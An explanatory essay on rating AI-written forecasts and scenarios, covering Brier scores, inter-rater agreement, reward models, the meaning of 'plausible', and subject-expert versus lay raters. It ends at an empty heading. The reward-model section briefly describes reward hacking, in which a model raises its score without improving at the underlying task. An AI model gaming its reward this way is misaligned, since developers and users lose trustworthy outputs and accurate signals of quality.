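# How people and AI models judge the plausibility of AI reasoning about the future

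## What is being rated and how ratings are measured

Language models now write a lot of text about the future, from one-line probability forecasts to policy papers and long scenarios. Nobody can check this text against events that haven't happened yet, so people or other language models rate it, and developers use the ratings to compare and train models.

Suppose an analyst asks a model, "Will country X restrict exports of mineral Y within a year?" The model returns a probability of 30% and a 300-word rationale, which is the written reasoning that accompanies the number. The rationale starts from a base rate, or how often such things have happened before. Governments of comparable producers brought in restrictions in about one year out of five, or 20%. It then gives two reasons to go above 20% (X holds an election in the spring, and its mining ministry has drafted a licensing law) and one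 reason not to go much further (X's largest customer has just signed a long supply contract).

X, Y and the figures are invented, but forecasting research has long used this format. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with rationales from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Human forecasters wrote the rationales, half of which were 35 words or shorter.

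### Forecasts, policy analyses and scenarios

The question about mineral Y will resolve, meaning that its outcome will become known. After a year, X will either have restricted exports or not. This works only if the question's writer defined "restriction" beforehand, since a ban surely counts but a new export tax might not.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions of this kind. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the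 ten best AI bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time. The person who rates the mineral Y answer may therefore be a worse forecaster than the system that wrote it.

A policy analysis is harder to check, because it concerns what a decision would bring about. Suppose the analyst's government imports Y and wants to know whether a stockpile would make X less likely to restrict exports. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes two easily confused questions. The conditional question is how likely a restriction is if the government builds the stockpile. A forecast on this question can be scored only if the government does build it; otherwise, a prediction market would have to refund its bets. The causal question is whether the stockpile itself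 changes what X does. An answer to this can't be checked against what happens, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without the stockpile.

The two answers can even point in opposite directions. Officials might build a stockpile because they have heard that X is preparing a restriction, so restrictions would follow stockpiles fairly often even if each stockpile made a restriction somewhat less likely. In Alexander's example, a party wins an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy then stays bad.

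When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before Alexander wrote, the systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. The experts he consulted in November 2026 still placed AI below top superforecasters. To study the causal question, the institute has turned to *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, which they can't do with real events.

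Raters of policy text can also score narrower qualities than whether the policy would work, so a text could get full marks and still recommend a policy that fails. In *Sci2Pol* (2025), language models write briefs for policymakers from scientific papers. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores texts, then rates each brief from 0 to 5 on contextual depth, hallucination risk (whether every claim traces back to the paper or to common knowledge), readability and actionability.

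Speculative scenarios may never resolve. If the model writes three pages on how a cartel of Y producers could reshape the car industry by 2050, readers can't wait for the result, and by 2050 they would probably disagree about whether it had happened. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents take on particular job tasks. Forty-five workers rated 450 of these, drawn from their own occupations, and gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. An AI judge rated the whole collection and gave an average of 4.81. Because the workers rated only a subset, the gap between the averages is only suggestive. Neither average measures how many of the scenarios will come true. One of the most common risks in the collection, the gradual loss of workers' skills,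 has no deadline after which anyone could conclude that it hadn't happened.

### Why people rate instead of waiting

Even a forecast that is sure to resolve takes time to do so. The mineral Y question takes a year to resolve. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days. The Forecasting Research Institute can publish a preliminary ranking after about ten days, but only by relying on questions that software generates from data series such as share prices. At least 225 of these questions must have resolved first.

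A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance can seem wrong when it happens. If X does restrict exports, the analyst learns very little about whether 30% was a reasonable estimate. A rating is available within minutes and applies to the reasoning in this particular text.

People use ratings for evaluation and training. In evaluation, an organisation uses them to choose between models, or a reader uses them to decide which answers to discard. In training, a developer feeds them back so that the model produces more of whatever scored well. Errors do more harm in training, because a consistent error there affects everything the model writes afterwards, while a bad rating in an evaluation affects the judgement of only one text.

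Raters' tasks vary between studies. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) asks raters to judge a proposed answer to a question on a scale where 1 is impossible, 2 technically possible, 3 plausible, 4 likely and 5 very likely. They see the answer alone, with an argument for it, with an argument against it, or with both. In the ACE tournament, the raters were forecasters who had already answered the same questions. They rated other people's rationales from 1, "not at all useful", to 5, "extremely useful", without seeing the probability that went with each rationale. For the mineral Y answer, a rater using the first scale would judge how likely the event is, while an ACE rater would judge how useful the 300 words are.

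### Scoring the forecast itself

To find out whether ratings are worth anything, researchers compare them with accuracy on questions that have resolved. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The model's forecast was a 30% chance that X would restrict exports, so its score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if X does and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if X does not. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

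Because the error is squared, a model gets the best expected score by honestly reporting the probability its evidence supports. Suppose that probability is 30%. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Lowering the number to 10% to sound more decisive raises the expected score to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse.

Some questions are harder than others, so forecasters can get better raw Brier scores by picking easy ones. Karvetski and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each forecast's Brier score from the score of the crowd's forecast, which they define as the median of the previous eleven forecasts by different people. A positive result means that the forecast beat the crowd. If the crowd gives a 20% chance that X will restrict exports of mineral Y and the model gives 30%, the model's result is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if X leaves exports alone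 and 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 if X restricts them.

Forecast-level accuracy is the accuracy of a single forecast. Forecaster-level accuracy is one person's accuracy averaged over many questions. For their main comparisons, Karvetski and colleagues required at least ten questions per person in a season. Averaging cancels much of the luck in single outcomes, so almost any predictor of accuracy looks stronger at the forecaster level. A study that reports only forecaster-level results may therefore be little help in deciding whether to believe a particular forecast.

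### Comparing scores: correlation and kappa

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they rise and fall exactly together). Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for. If two raters' marks correlate at .33, one rater's marks account for about 11% of the variation in the other's.

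Correlation ignores harshness. A rater who always gives exactly one point less than a colleague correlates with that colleague perfectly, yet the two never give the same text the same score. For that kind of inter-rater agreement researchers often report kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

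A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give.

The correction for chance makes a large difference when most texts get the same verdict. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers like the one on mineral Y into sound and unsound. Each calls 80 of them sound, and they give the same verdict on 70. If each rater had called 80% of the answers sound at random, both would say "sound" 64% of the time and both would say "unsound" 4% of the time, so they would agree on about 68 answers. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

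In the ACE tournament, Karvetski and colleagues compared 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 rationales in common. On the five-point scale, the average kappa was .24 and the average correlation was .33. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories (3 or below, and above 3), the raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa fell to .12. The raters were experienced forecasters with a shared checklist of good forecasting practice, so neither ignorance of the task nor the lack of a rubric (a written guide defining each score) explains the disagreement very well.

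AI models agreed with each other much more than the human raters did. The same researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro look for sixty reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers, in each rationale and score each pattern 0, 1 or 2. Kappa between the two models was .59. The comparison is a bit unfair to the humans, because deciding whether a rationale shows, say, "statistical reasoning" is a narrower task than deciding how useful it is overall. Agreement also doesn't make the ratings right, since two raters with the same bias will agree very well.

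Unweighted kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions penalise larger gaps more heavily and are usually the better choice for a five-point scale.

### How ratings become a reward model

People can rate perhaps thousands of answers, but training a model may require scores for far more. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a reward model as a learned function that predicts a score reflecting human preferences or some measure of quality for the task. The model in training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

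The ratings can come from people, which is expensive, or from an AI judge, which is cheap but adds its own biases, such as a preference for its own writing. When a correct answer is available, as in much of mathematics, developers can skip ratings and reward correctness directly. An export forecast can't be checked until the year ends, and the 2050 scenario may never be checkable, which makes it an unverifiable task. In such cases, developers have to use ratings as a substitute for correctness. Pan and colleagues treat reward hacking as a pervasive failure of this kind of training. In reward hacking, a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure.

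### Sound reasoning or appealing text

Some readers would prefer a version of the mineral Y answer that also ended at 30% but left out the base rate, opened with a tense scene in X's mining ministry, quoted two confident officials and never explained why the number was 30% and not 60%.

The original has higher methodological quality, which is how sound the reasoning is, including its evidence, base rates, treatment of alternatives and whether the conclusion fits. The rewrite may have more audience resonance, which is how much a text appeals to readers, whether or not the reasoning is sound. The central question about any set of ratings is which of these two properties the scores reflect.

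Karvetski and colleagues point out that decision-makers can often tell when an explanation sounds detailed or persuasive, but that such explanations do not necessarily come with accurate forecasts. In the ACE data, average ratings correlated with forecast-level accuracy at only .07. This doesn't show whether the ratings tracked methodological quality, because a forecast can miss despite careful reasoning or succeed by luck. Ratings may also depend on who is reading. A subject expert, a practised forecaster with a scored record and a lay rater could each reward different qualities in the same rationale.

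## Choosing the question: possible, likely, well reasoned or convincing

Even a single rater can reward different qualities in the same rationale, depending on what the rating form seems to ask. If a form shows the answer about mineral Y and asks "How plausible is this?", the rater could hear any of four questions:

- Could it happen? The rater checks whether anything rules out an export restriction within the year.
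- How likely is it? The rater estimates the chance of a restriction.
- Is it well argued? The rater judges methodological quality, such as whether the base rate and the other evidence support 30%.
- Does it convince me? The rater reports the text's effect on them, which is close to audience resonance.

Possibility and likelihood concern what X will do, so a rater could judge both without reading the 300-word rationale. The rater would have to read it to judge whether it is well argued or convincing.

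Existing scales don't always distinguish these questions. *Arguments that Alter Minds* puts "plausible" at 3 on a scale from impossible to very likely, so it means something between technically possible and likely. Workers gave La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios an average rating of 4.03 out of 5, which is alarming if they were judging how likely the scenarios were, but unremarkable if they were judging only whether the scenarios could happen.

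People who study the future professionally also often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" interchangeably, as Van der Helm (2006) observed in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*. Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, still found no consensus on what plausibility means or how to measure it.

### Plausibility as fit with prior knowledge

*A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) describes a rough consensus among cognitive scientists that people find a scenario plausible when it fits what they know to have happened before. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" fits because people know that sharp objects burst balloons. If the balloon melts instead, readers can make sense of the sentence only by assuming that the pin was extremely hot.

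In Connell and Keane's theory, a scenario is more plausible when several separate pieces of knowledge support it. It is less plausible when the explanation connecting its events is long or convoluted, or relies on something hypothetical, like the hot pin. Strong support can make a complicated scenario plausible, but relying on something hypothetical makes even a simple, well-supported scenario less plausible.

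They built the theory into a computer program. Given two sentences such as "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled", the program searches a store of everyday facts for chains of conditions that would connect them. In one chain, dogs are predators and foxes are prey, so the hounds are growling at the fox because they are hunting it. The program counts the chains, measures their average length and counts how many need no extra assumptions. It turns these three numbers into a rating from 0 to 10.

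For pairs in which one event causes the other, the program found about eleven chains on average, five of them free of conjecture. For unrelated pairs it found about one, and none free of conjecture. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at .78. When the researchers almost entirely removed any one of the three numbers from the formula, the correlation fell to .61 or lower. This is good evidence about short descriptions of everyday events, but nobody in the study judged anything like an export forecast.

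Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016), in *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition*, define plausibility as a judgement of potential truth. Someone who finds an explanation plausible accepts it only provisionally, partly because a rival explanation may be plausible too. For example, people may find it plausible both that wastewater from fracking has made earthquakes more frequent in Oklahoma and that the increase is natural.

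A rater can give 4 out of 5 for plausibility both to "X will restrict exports" and to "X will leave exports alone". Probability doesn't allow this, because the probabilities of all the rival explanations must add up to 1, so a rater who puts the restriction at 30% has to put its absence at 70%. Plausibility ratings also only rank claims. A claim rated 4 is more plausible than one rated 2, but not twice as plausible, and the 4 can't be converted into a percentage.

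Lombardi and colleagues limit their definition of plausibility to explanations, so applying it to forecasts extends it. They concede that participants in their studies, who rated claims about climate change from 1 to 10, may have confused plausibility with probability or belief. But those participants often rated two rival explanations as highly plausible, which they wouldn't have done if they had been judging probability.

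Plausibility judgements depend on more than how well a claim fits what people already know. Lombardi and colleagues report that people found a text's claims about climate change more plausible when they trusted its author. They also argue that people often judge plausibility quickly and without noticing. Deliberate thought can change these judgements. In one study they describe, readers given a goal that made them think a text through relied less on how easily a claim fitted their existing understanding.

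### Why scenario planners avoid probability

Scenario planners write several contrasting stories about the future so that an organisation can test its plans against each. Many planners choose plausibility over probability. Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, argue that nobody can give scenarios precise probabilities in turbulent conditions. Their approach looks for scenarios that the group finds "plausible, challenging, and useful". They use "plausible" to mean neither too improbable nor too familiar.

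Part of the objection to probability is that it needs a complete list of outcomes. An analyst might divide 100% between a ban on exports of Y, a quota, a tax and no restriction. If X's government instead buys the mines and sells only to its allies, the analyst will have given no probability to what happened. A group that asks only what is plausible can add that story at any time without having to judge the others less plausible.

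In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire defended the choice by drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who thought that people construct the future by imagining it. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), a scenario is plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", which is close to saying that it could happen. Urueña López distinguishes two roles for plausibility in these exercises, limiting which scenarios a group will consider and helping the group imagine futures at all.

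*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramirez and Selin, 2014) traces the history of both words and argues that the field should look for ways to combine them rather than choose between them.

The planners' position leads to a testable prediction. If "plausible" covers everything probable and more, people asked for plausible extremes should give more extreme answers than people asked for probable ones.

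### Testing the words "probable", "plausible" and "surprising"

Derbyshire later ran this test with Dhami and three other co-authors in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025). They took one step from Intuitive Logics, a popular scenario-planning method. At this step, planners look at a diagram of the forces that drive some outcome and name the two most extreme values that are still plausible. The researchers changed the word "plausible" and compared the values people gave.

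The participants were 264 native English speakers with university degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each worked alone for about 20 minutes, starting with a short training exercise, and considered deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the UK. For each issue, they saw a diagram of causes. The COVID-19 diagram, for example, showed vaccine immunity and social contact leading to infections, hospital admissions and deaths. They also saw the latest figures. In August 2021 there were 2,989 deaths, and the median house price was £264,244.

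Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for the median house price in August 2022. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and the third "surprising" values. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one issue and a more complex one for the other. The average low and high answers were:

| Word in the question | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
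|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £232,517 to £298,930 | £230,608 to £315,986 | 1,531 to 6,654 | 1,453 to 6,625 |
| Plausible | £215,673 to £315,797 | £227,883 to £310,740 | 1,661 to 5,693 | 1,274 to 12,012 |
| Surprising | £191,525 to £365,776 | £190,830 to £403,449 | 1,138 to 41,095 | 2,490 to 12,610 |

(The article labels these figures as differences from the starting value, but subtracting the low from the high gives the reported range, so they must be the estimates themselves.)

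The word "surprising" clearly widened the range of house prices. The gap was 0.66 standard deviations between the "surprising" and "plausible" groups, and 0.85 between "surprising" and "probable". For deaths the gaps were smaller, at 0.29 and 0.33. The averages for deaths are also easily skewed. Answers in the cell that averaged 41,095 had a standard deviation of 124,013, so a few people must have written very large numbers. The diagram's complexity had no significant effect on the range for either issue.

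The "plausible" and "probable" ranges barely differed. For deaths, the difference was not statistically significant. For house prices, the "plausible" range was wider by 0.27 standard deviations. That difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = .039), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but a two-sided test would have given about .08, which misses the usual threshold. In two of the four columns of the table, the "plausible" range is narrower. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small one. Still, the results give little support to the idea that the word "plausible" leads people to consider a much wider range than "probable" does.

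At the end, participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with eleven statements about their own group's word, such as "An outcome is plausible if it is likely to happen". The researchers then looked for clusters of statements that people tended to score alike. In the "surprising" group, likelihood and a coherent story fell into a single cluster, which amounts to "unsurprising". In the "plausible" group, one cluster contained being likely, having strong evidence and having happened many times before, while another contained coherent causes, a compelling story and nothing to block the outcome. The "probable" group also separated likelihood from coherence, but grouped past occurrence with coherence.

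Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people interpret "probable" and "plausible" similarly. The numerical estimates support this conclusion better than the questionnaire does, because two of the three groups could tell the ideas apart when they saw them written down. The "plausible" group put coherent causes and a compelling story in the same cluster, which is more worrying for someone designing a rating form. Raters who see these as one quality may struggle to score methodological quality separately from audience resonance.

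### How a plausibility scale can penalise a correct forecast

If people judge plausibility by fit with what they already know, they will tend to rate a forecast that departs from their expectations as less plausible, whether or not it is right. For example, a second answer about mineral Y gives a 70% chance of a restriction. It starts from the same 20% base rate, then adds that X's customs agency has just advertised for forty mineral inspectors. The agency did the same before X restricted two other minerals.

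A rater who would have said 20% will probably find this answer less plausible than the original. According to Connell and Keane's theory, this would be because the rater has no experience of job advertisements predicting trade policy, and because the argument needs extra steps and assumes a plan that the government hasn't announced.

Some of this caution is justified. If an argument needs three separate steps and each has an 80% chance of holding, all three hold only about half the time. (Readers can also make the opposite mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, and find a story more likely because it has more detail.) The rater's 20% might also be the better estimate. If the true chance is 20%, the expected Brier score is 0.41 for a 70% forecast and 0.16 for a 20% forecast. But if the advertisements make the chance 70%, the expected scores are 0.21 for the surprising forecast and 0.46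 for the one the rater finds plausible.

How much harm the penalty does depends on whether the rater or the forecaster knows more. It is most harmful when a system has found something its raters don't know, which is also when its forecast would be most useful to them. None of the studies above measured the penalty directly. Derbyshire and colleagues asked people to produce numbers, and Connell and Keane asked them to judge pairs of sentences. It is reasonable to infer from both studies that raters would mark down a well-supported but surprising rationale, but that inference still needs testing.

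Scenario planners could reply that this criticism treats a scenario as a forecast. Ramírez and colleagues want scenarios to challenge an organisation's assumptions. Under their definition, a story can fail by being too familiar, so they may rate a surprising scenario above a safe one.

They could also object that the experiment left out discussion, the most important part of the process. Selin (2011), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes a national project on nanotechnology in which plausibility was negotiated. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, values such exercises for the open scrutiny of which futures are plausible and desirable, rather than for prediction. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that a real exercise can take a group several days and that their own participants were non-experts working alone.

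Ramírez and colleagues give the engine maker Rolls-Royce as an example. About 25 of its managers researched topics such as migration and counterfeit parts, then met for three days to write scenarios for 2040. The company started with twelve scenarios, ended with three, and then rejected investment proposals that didn't take all three into account. This is evidence that the scenarios influenced decisions, but it is harder to say whether they improved them. One of the article's authors had also been a director at the company.

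The reply is a fair defence of workshops, but a much weaker defence of plausibility scales on rating forms, because someone who scores model outputs alone has no group to question their first impression. A familiar scenario also loses no points for being familiar unless raters separately score whether it challenges current assumptions.

### Scoring the mineral Y answers

The table below shows how one invented rater might score three answers about mineral Y. The first is the original rationale and the second is the more dramatic rewrite, both with a forecast of 30%. The third is the 70% forecast based on the job advertisements. Before reading any of them, the rater put the chance of a restriction at 20%. The probabilities in the table are the rater's own estimates after reading each answer separately, and the last two rows use a scale from 1 to 5.

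| Question | Original (30%) | Rewrite (30%) | Job advertisements (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could X restrict exports within a year? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How likely is it that X will? | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| How well does the reasoning support the stated probability? | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| How convincing is the answer? | 3 | 5 | 2 |

All three answers are equally possible, since they concern the same event and nothing rules it out. The rewrite is the most convincing but the worst argued. The job-advertisement answer is as well argued as the original and moves the rater's estimate the most, from 20% to 35%. It is still the least convincing, because 35% is far from 70%.

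If the only question on the form had been "How plausible is this?", four raters with exactly the same views about X and the text could have given the original different ratings. One could have given it a 5 because a restriction was certainly possible, another a 2 because it was fairly unlikely, a third a 4 for its reasoning, and the fourth a 3 for its effect on the reader. The average, 3.5, would not measure any of these four qualities, and the differences would look like poor inter-rater agreement.

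### Which wording suits which purpose

Someone compiling a list of risks needs to know what could happen. A good wording is "Does anything rule this out within the period? If so, what?" The second part matters because almost any scenario passes a bare "could it happen?", and because other people can check a named obstacle. Asking for surprising outcomes, as Derbyshire and colleagues recommend, should bring in more extreme possibilities, though some will be wild, as the estimates of deaths were.

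If a decision depends on how likely something is, such as whether to pay for a stockpile, the form should ask for a percentage and give a deadline: "What is the probability that X will restrict exports of Y by 31 December?" If the form also defines "restrict", the answers can be given Brier scores after the deadline. Ratings on a scale from "implausible" to "very plausible" can't be scored this way, and readers can't tell whether a 4 means 40% or 80%.

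If the aim is to compare models by their reasoning, or to train one to reason better, the question should be about the argument: "Leaving aside whether you agree with the forecast, how well do the evidence and reasoning support the stated probability?" A rater who would have said 20% can then judge the 70% answer fairly. The wording alone probably won't stop raters from rewarding a compelling story, because the two went together so closely in the questionnaire, so the form also needs a scoring guide that breaks the judgement into parts.

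"How convincing is this?" is the right question for someone who wants to know how a text affects its readers, for example before publishing it. It is more informative to ask raters for a probability before and after they read the rationale. In the table, the rater's probability rose from 20% to 30% after reading the rewrite, although the rewrite gave no base rate and did not explain its number. A shift like that is a reason to examine the text more closely and should not count in the text's favour.

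People who reuse ratings that others collected with the word "plausible" can get some idea of how the raters understood the word by asking similar raters to score both a claim and its opposite. If the same people give high marks to both "X will restrict exports" and "X will not restrict exports", they weren't rating likelihood, so their scores can't be read as forecasts.

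## Choosing the raters: subject experts, practised forecasters and the public

People answer even a well-worded question differently, partly because they notice different things. Suppose three people rate the original rationale about mineral Y, which starts from a 20% base rate and reaches 30% mainly because of X's spring election and draft licensing law.

One rater is a subject expert, someone with professional knowledge of the topic. She is a lawyer who works on mining in X, and she knows that the draft law covers permits to dig, not exports, which removes one of the two reasons for going above 20%. Another is a practised forecaster, who has a long record of scored forecasts but knows little about X. He asks whether the election should count at all, because the countries used to calculate the base rate held elections too. The last is a lay rater, with neither background. She notices that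 the rationale never explains how much the supply contract matters, and she can say how badly a shortage of Y would affect her, but she would probably miss the other two problems.

These raters are invented, and the division of labour between them is partly guesswork. Researchers know a fair amount about whether subject experts can forecast, but much less about whether they can judge other people's forecasts well.

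### Subject knowledge and forecasting skill

The best-known evidence is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which covers about 20 years of predictions by 284 experts. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was.

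On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. In a passage quoted by Marquette University Law School, Tetlock writes that having a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information made "virtually no difference". According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, experts did about as well as "dilettantes" (professionals forecasting outside their own field), and both did better than undergraduates.

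According to the same summary, forecasters tended to overestimate the probability that the status quo would change, and experts did this more than dilettantes. A subject expert might therefore mark down an answer about mineral Y for staying close to the base rate. The summary also reports that people who did well on short-term questions did well on long-term ones and on topics outside their expertise. That is a reason to choose raters of forecasts by their record, even if they have never worked on the topic.

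Fame was associated with lower accuracy. In The Jerusalem Post's *The Problem with Punditry*, Tetlock contrasts the hopeful view that pundits with poor records lose their platforms with the sceptical view that the media cater to popular prejudices, so famous experts could be less accurate than obscure ones. His results were closer to the sceptical view. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a stronger claim from a review, that accuracy fell as experts' self-confidence and renown rose and, beyond a certain point, as their depth of knowledge rose.

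The likely reason is that television bookers and reporters prefer guests who make strong, coherent points. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) quotes Tetlock's suggestion that experts, the media and the public may be "locked in a symbiotic triangle". This is audience resonance applied to people instead of texts, and an organisation that recruits its panel by reputation will favour the same people. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. She lost, so their Brier scores were 0.49 and at least 0.90. One election proves little about either group, but the overconfident experts had probably sounded more authoritative beforehand.

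The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident about controversial matters, not that they are wrong about what their field agrees on. This is a good objection, and it matters a lot for rating because the mining lawyer may be unable to predict what X's government will do but can still be right about what the draft law covers.

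In the same interview, though, Tetlock calls experts very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. Scenarios and lists of risks need these skills.

### What experts and laypeople contributed in the Futures Wheel study

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, compared risks that AI agents, experts and laypeople thought of. All three groups used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that puts a development in the middle of a page and asks what might follow from it, then what might follow from that. The researchers used three rounds and four applications of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers.

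Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each with a different attitude, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic", completed the exercise 30 times for each application. Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople worked through the same rounds alone. The experts had jobs relevant to the application they considered, such as teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot. Thirty-six of the 84 participants could ask an AI for suggestions.

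Another 290 domain experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They were managers, designers, developers, lawyers and healthcare workers, recruited online, who used AI at work and described themselves as at least moderately familiar with risk assessment. One panel of 170 rated the risks that came from the AI, and another of 120 rated those that came from people. For each risk, they scored likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, decided whether it was systemic (roughly, able to spread and affect whole markets or society), and rated their agreement with ten statements about its quality, including that it plausibly followed from the AI application.

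The laypeople wrote risks but didn't rate any. So the study compares the risks that experts and laypeople came up with, as judged by other experts, and can't show how the two groups' ratings would differ.

The table below gives the experts' average ratings of the AI's risks and of those that people wrote without AI help. (The researchers didn't report this comparison for the chatbot.)

| Rating | Toy: AI | Toy: people | Griefbot: AI | Griefbot: people | Death app: AI | Death app: people |
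|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "systemic" verdicts | 86% | 68% | 78% | 52% | 78% | 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Severity | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 3.54 |
| Plausibly follows from the application | 3.81 | 4.06 | 3.86 | 3.57 | 3.73 | 4.04 |

The difference in systemic scope is the firmest result, since it holds for every application in the table. However, the study's design partly produced this difference, because the researchers told the agents to end each chain with a systemic consequence and gave the raters a similar definition.

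The evidence on likelihood is weaker. The averages in Fröhling and colleagues' appendix don't support their claim that raters judged the human-written risks more likely and more severe than the AI's. On average, raters judged the human-written risks about as likely as the AI's for the toy and the death app, clearly less likely for the griefbot, and less severe in all three cases. These averages combine risks written by experts and laypeople, so the experts' risks alone may have scored higher.

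Experts also did not consistently take a wider view than laypeople. Without AI help, only 12% of the experts' griefbot risks counted as systemic, compared with 43% of the laypeople's, but all of the experts' death-app risks counted as systemic. Each group wrote only 7 to 20 risks per application, so a few risks could change these percentages a lot.

The researchers describe the laypeople's risks as more emotional. Laypeople wrote things like "A lot of people could die", whereas the agents wrote about "regulatory fragmentation" and "compliance costs". Nobody rated emotional tone, so this is the researchers' own reading. Some experts were just as blunt. One wrote of the chatbot that "Individuals could be harmed or killed", and the article quotes one line as typical of laypeople that the appendix attributes to an expert.

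Seven specialists, whom the researchers call domain leaders though four were doctoral students, also rated the risks and discussed them in interviews of 45 to 90 minutes. They judged about 75% of the AI's risks to be systemic, compared with 93% for the larger panel. The larger panel may have been too lenient, because its members had to agree that a sample risk was systemic to take part but were not tested on whether they could reject one that wasn't.

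The interviews are the study's best evidence of what subject experts can detect. One specialist doubted that anyone could trace "a collapse of social cohesion" back to griefbots. Another dismissed data breaches as a risk of "anything with AI". Together, the specialists added 19 risks they thought were missing, such as a child telling the toy about abuse and the disclosure never reaching a school or the police. But they didn't all apply the same standard. Of the two who assessed the death app, one called 58% of its risks systemic and the other 92%.

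### An earlier study of AI-written policy scenarios

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, used only laypeople as raters. The researchers had GPT-4 write short stories set in the United States in 2029, each about a harm from AI in the news media. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires labels on some AI-generated content, were in force. The researchers recruited 234 US residents online and assigned six of them to each of 117 stories to rate both versions.

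The original stories averaged 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility, and adding the law changed this by only 0.03. Average severity fell by 0.38 from 3.66, and the estimated number of people affected also fell. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people saw the law as effective against some harms, such as those to jobs and well-being, but not against others, such as polarisation.

In one story, a reader called Mary is stuck in a stream of partisan news. In the rewrite, an "AI-generated" label makes her suspicious, so she looks for human-written articles that argue the other side. Raters gave the original a severity score of 4.67, and the rewrite scored two points lower. But GPT-4 wrote Mary's reaction to the label, and the raters only registered that the second story ended better. People who study media behaviour would need to judge whether real readers pay attention to such labels, and the researchers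 say that policy experts would need to check the effects described.

The high plausibility score is not very informative either, because the form defined plausibility as "being reasonable to conclude something may happen", so raters were asked little more than whether the story could happen.

### Direct comparisons are scarce

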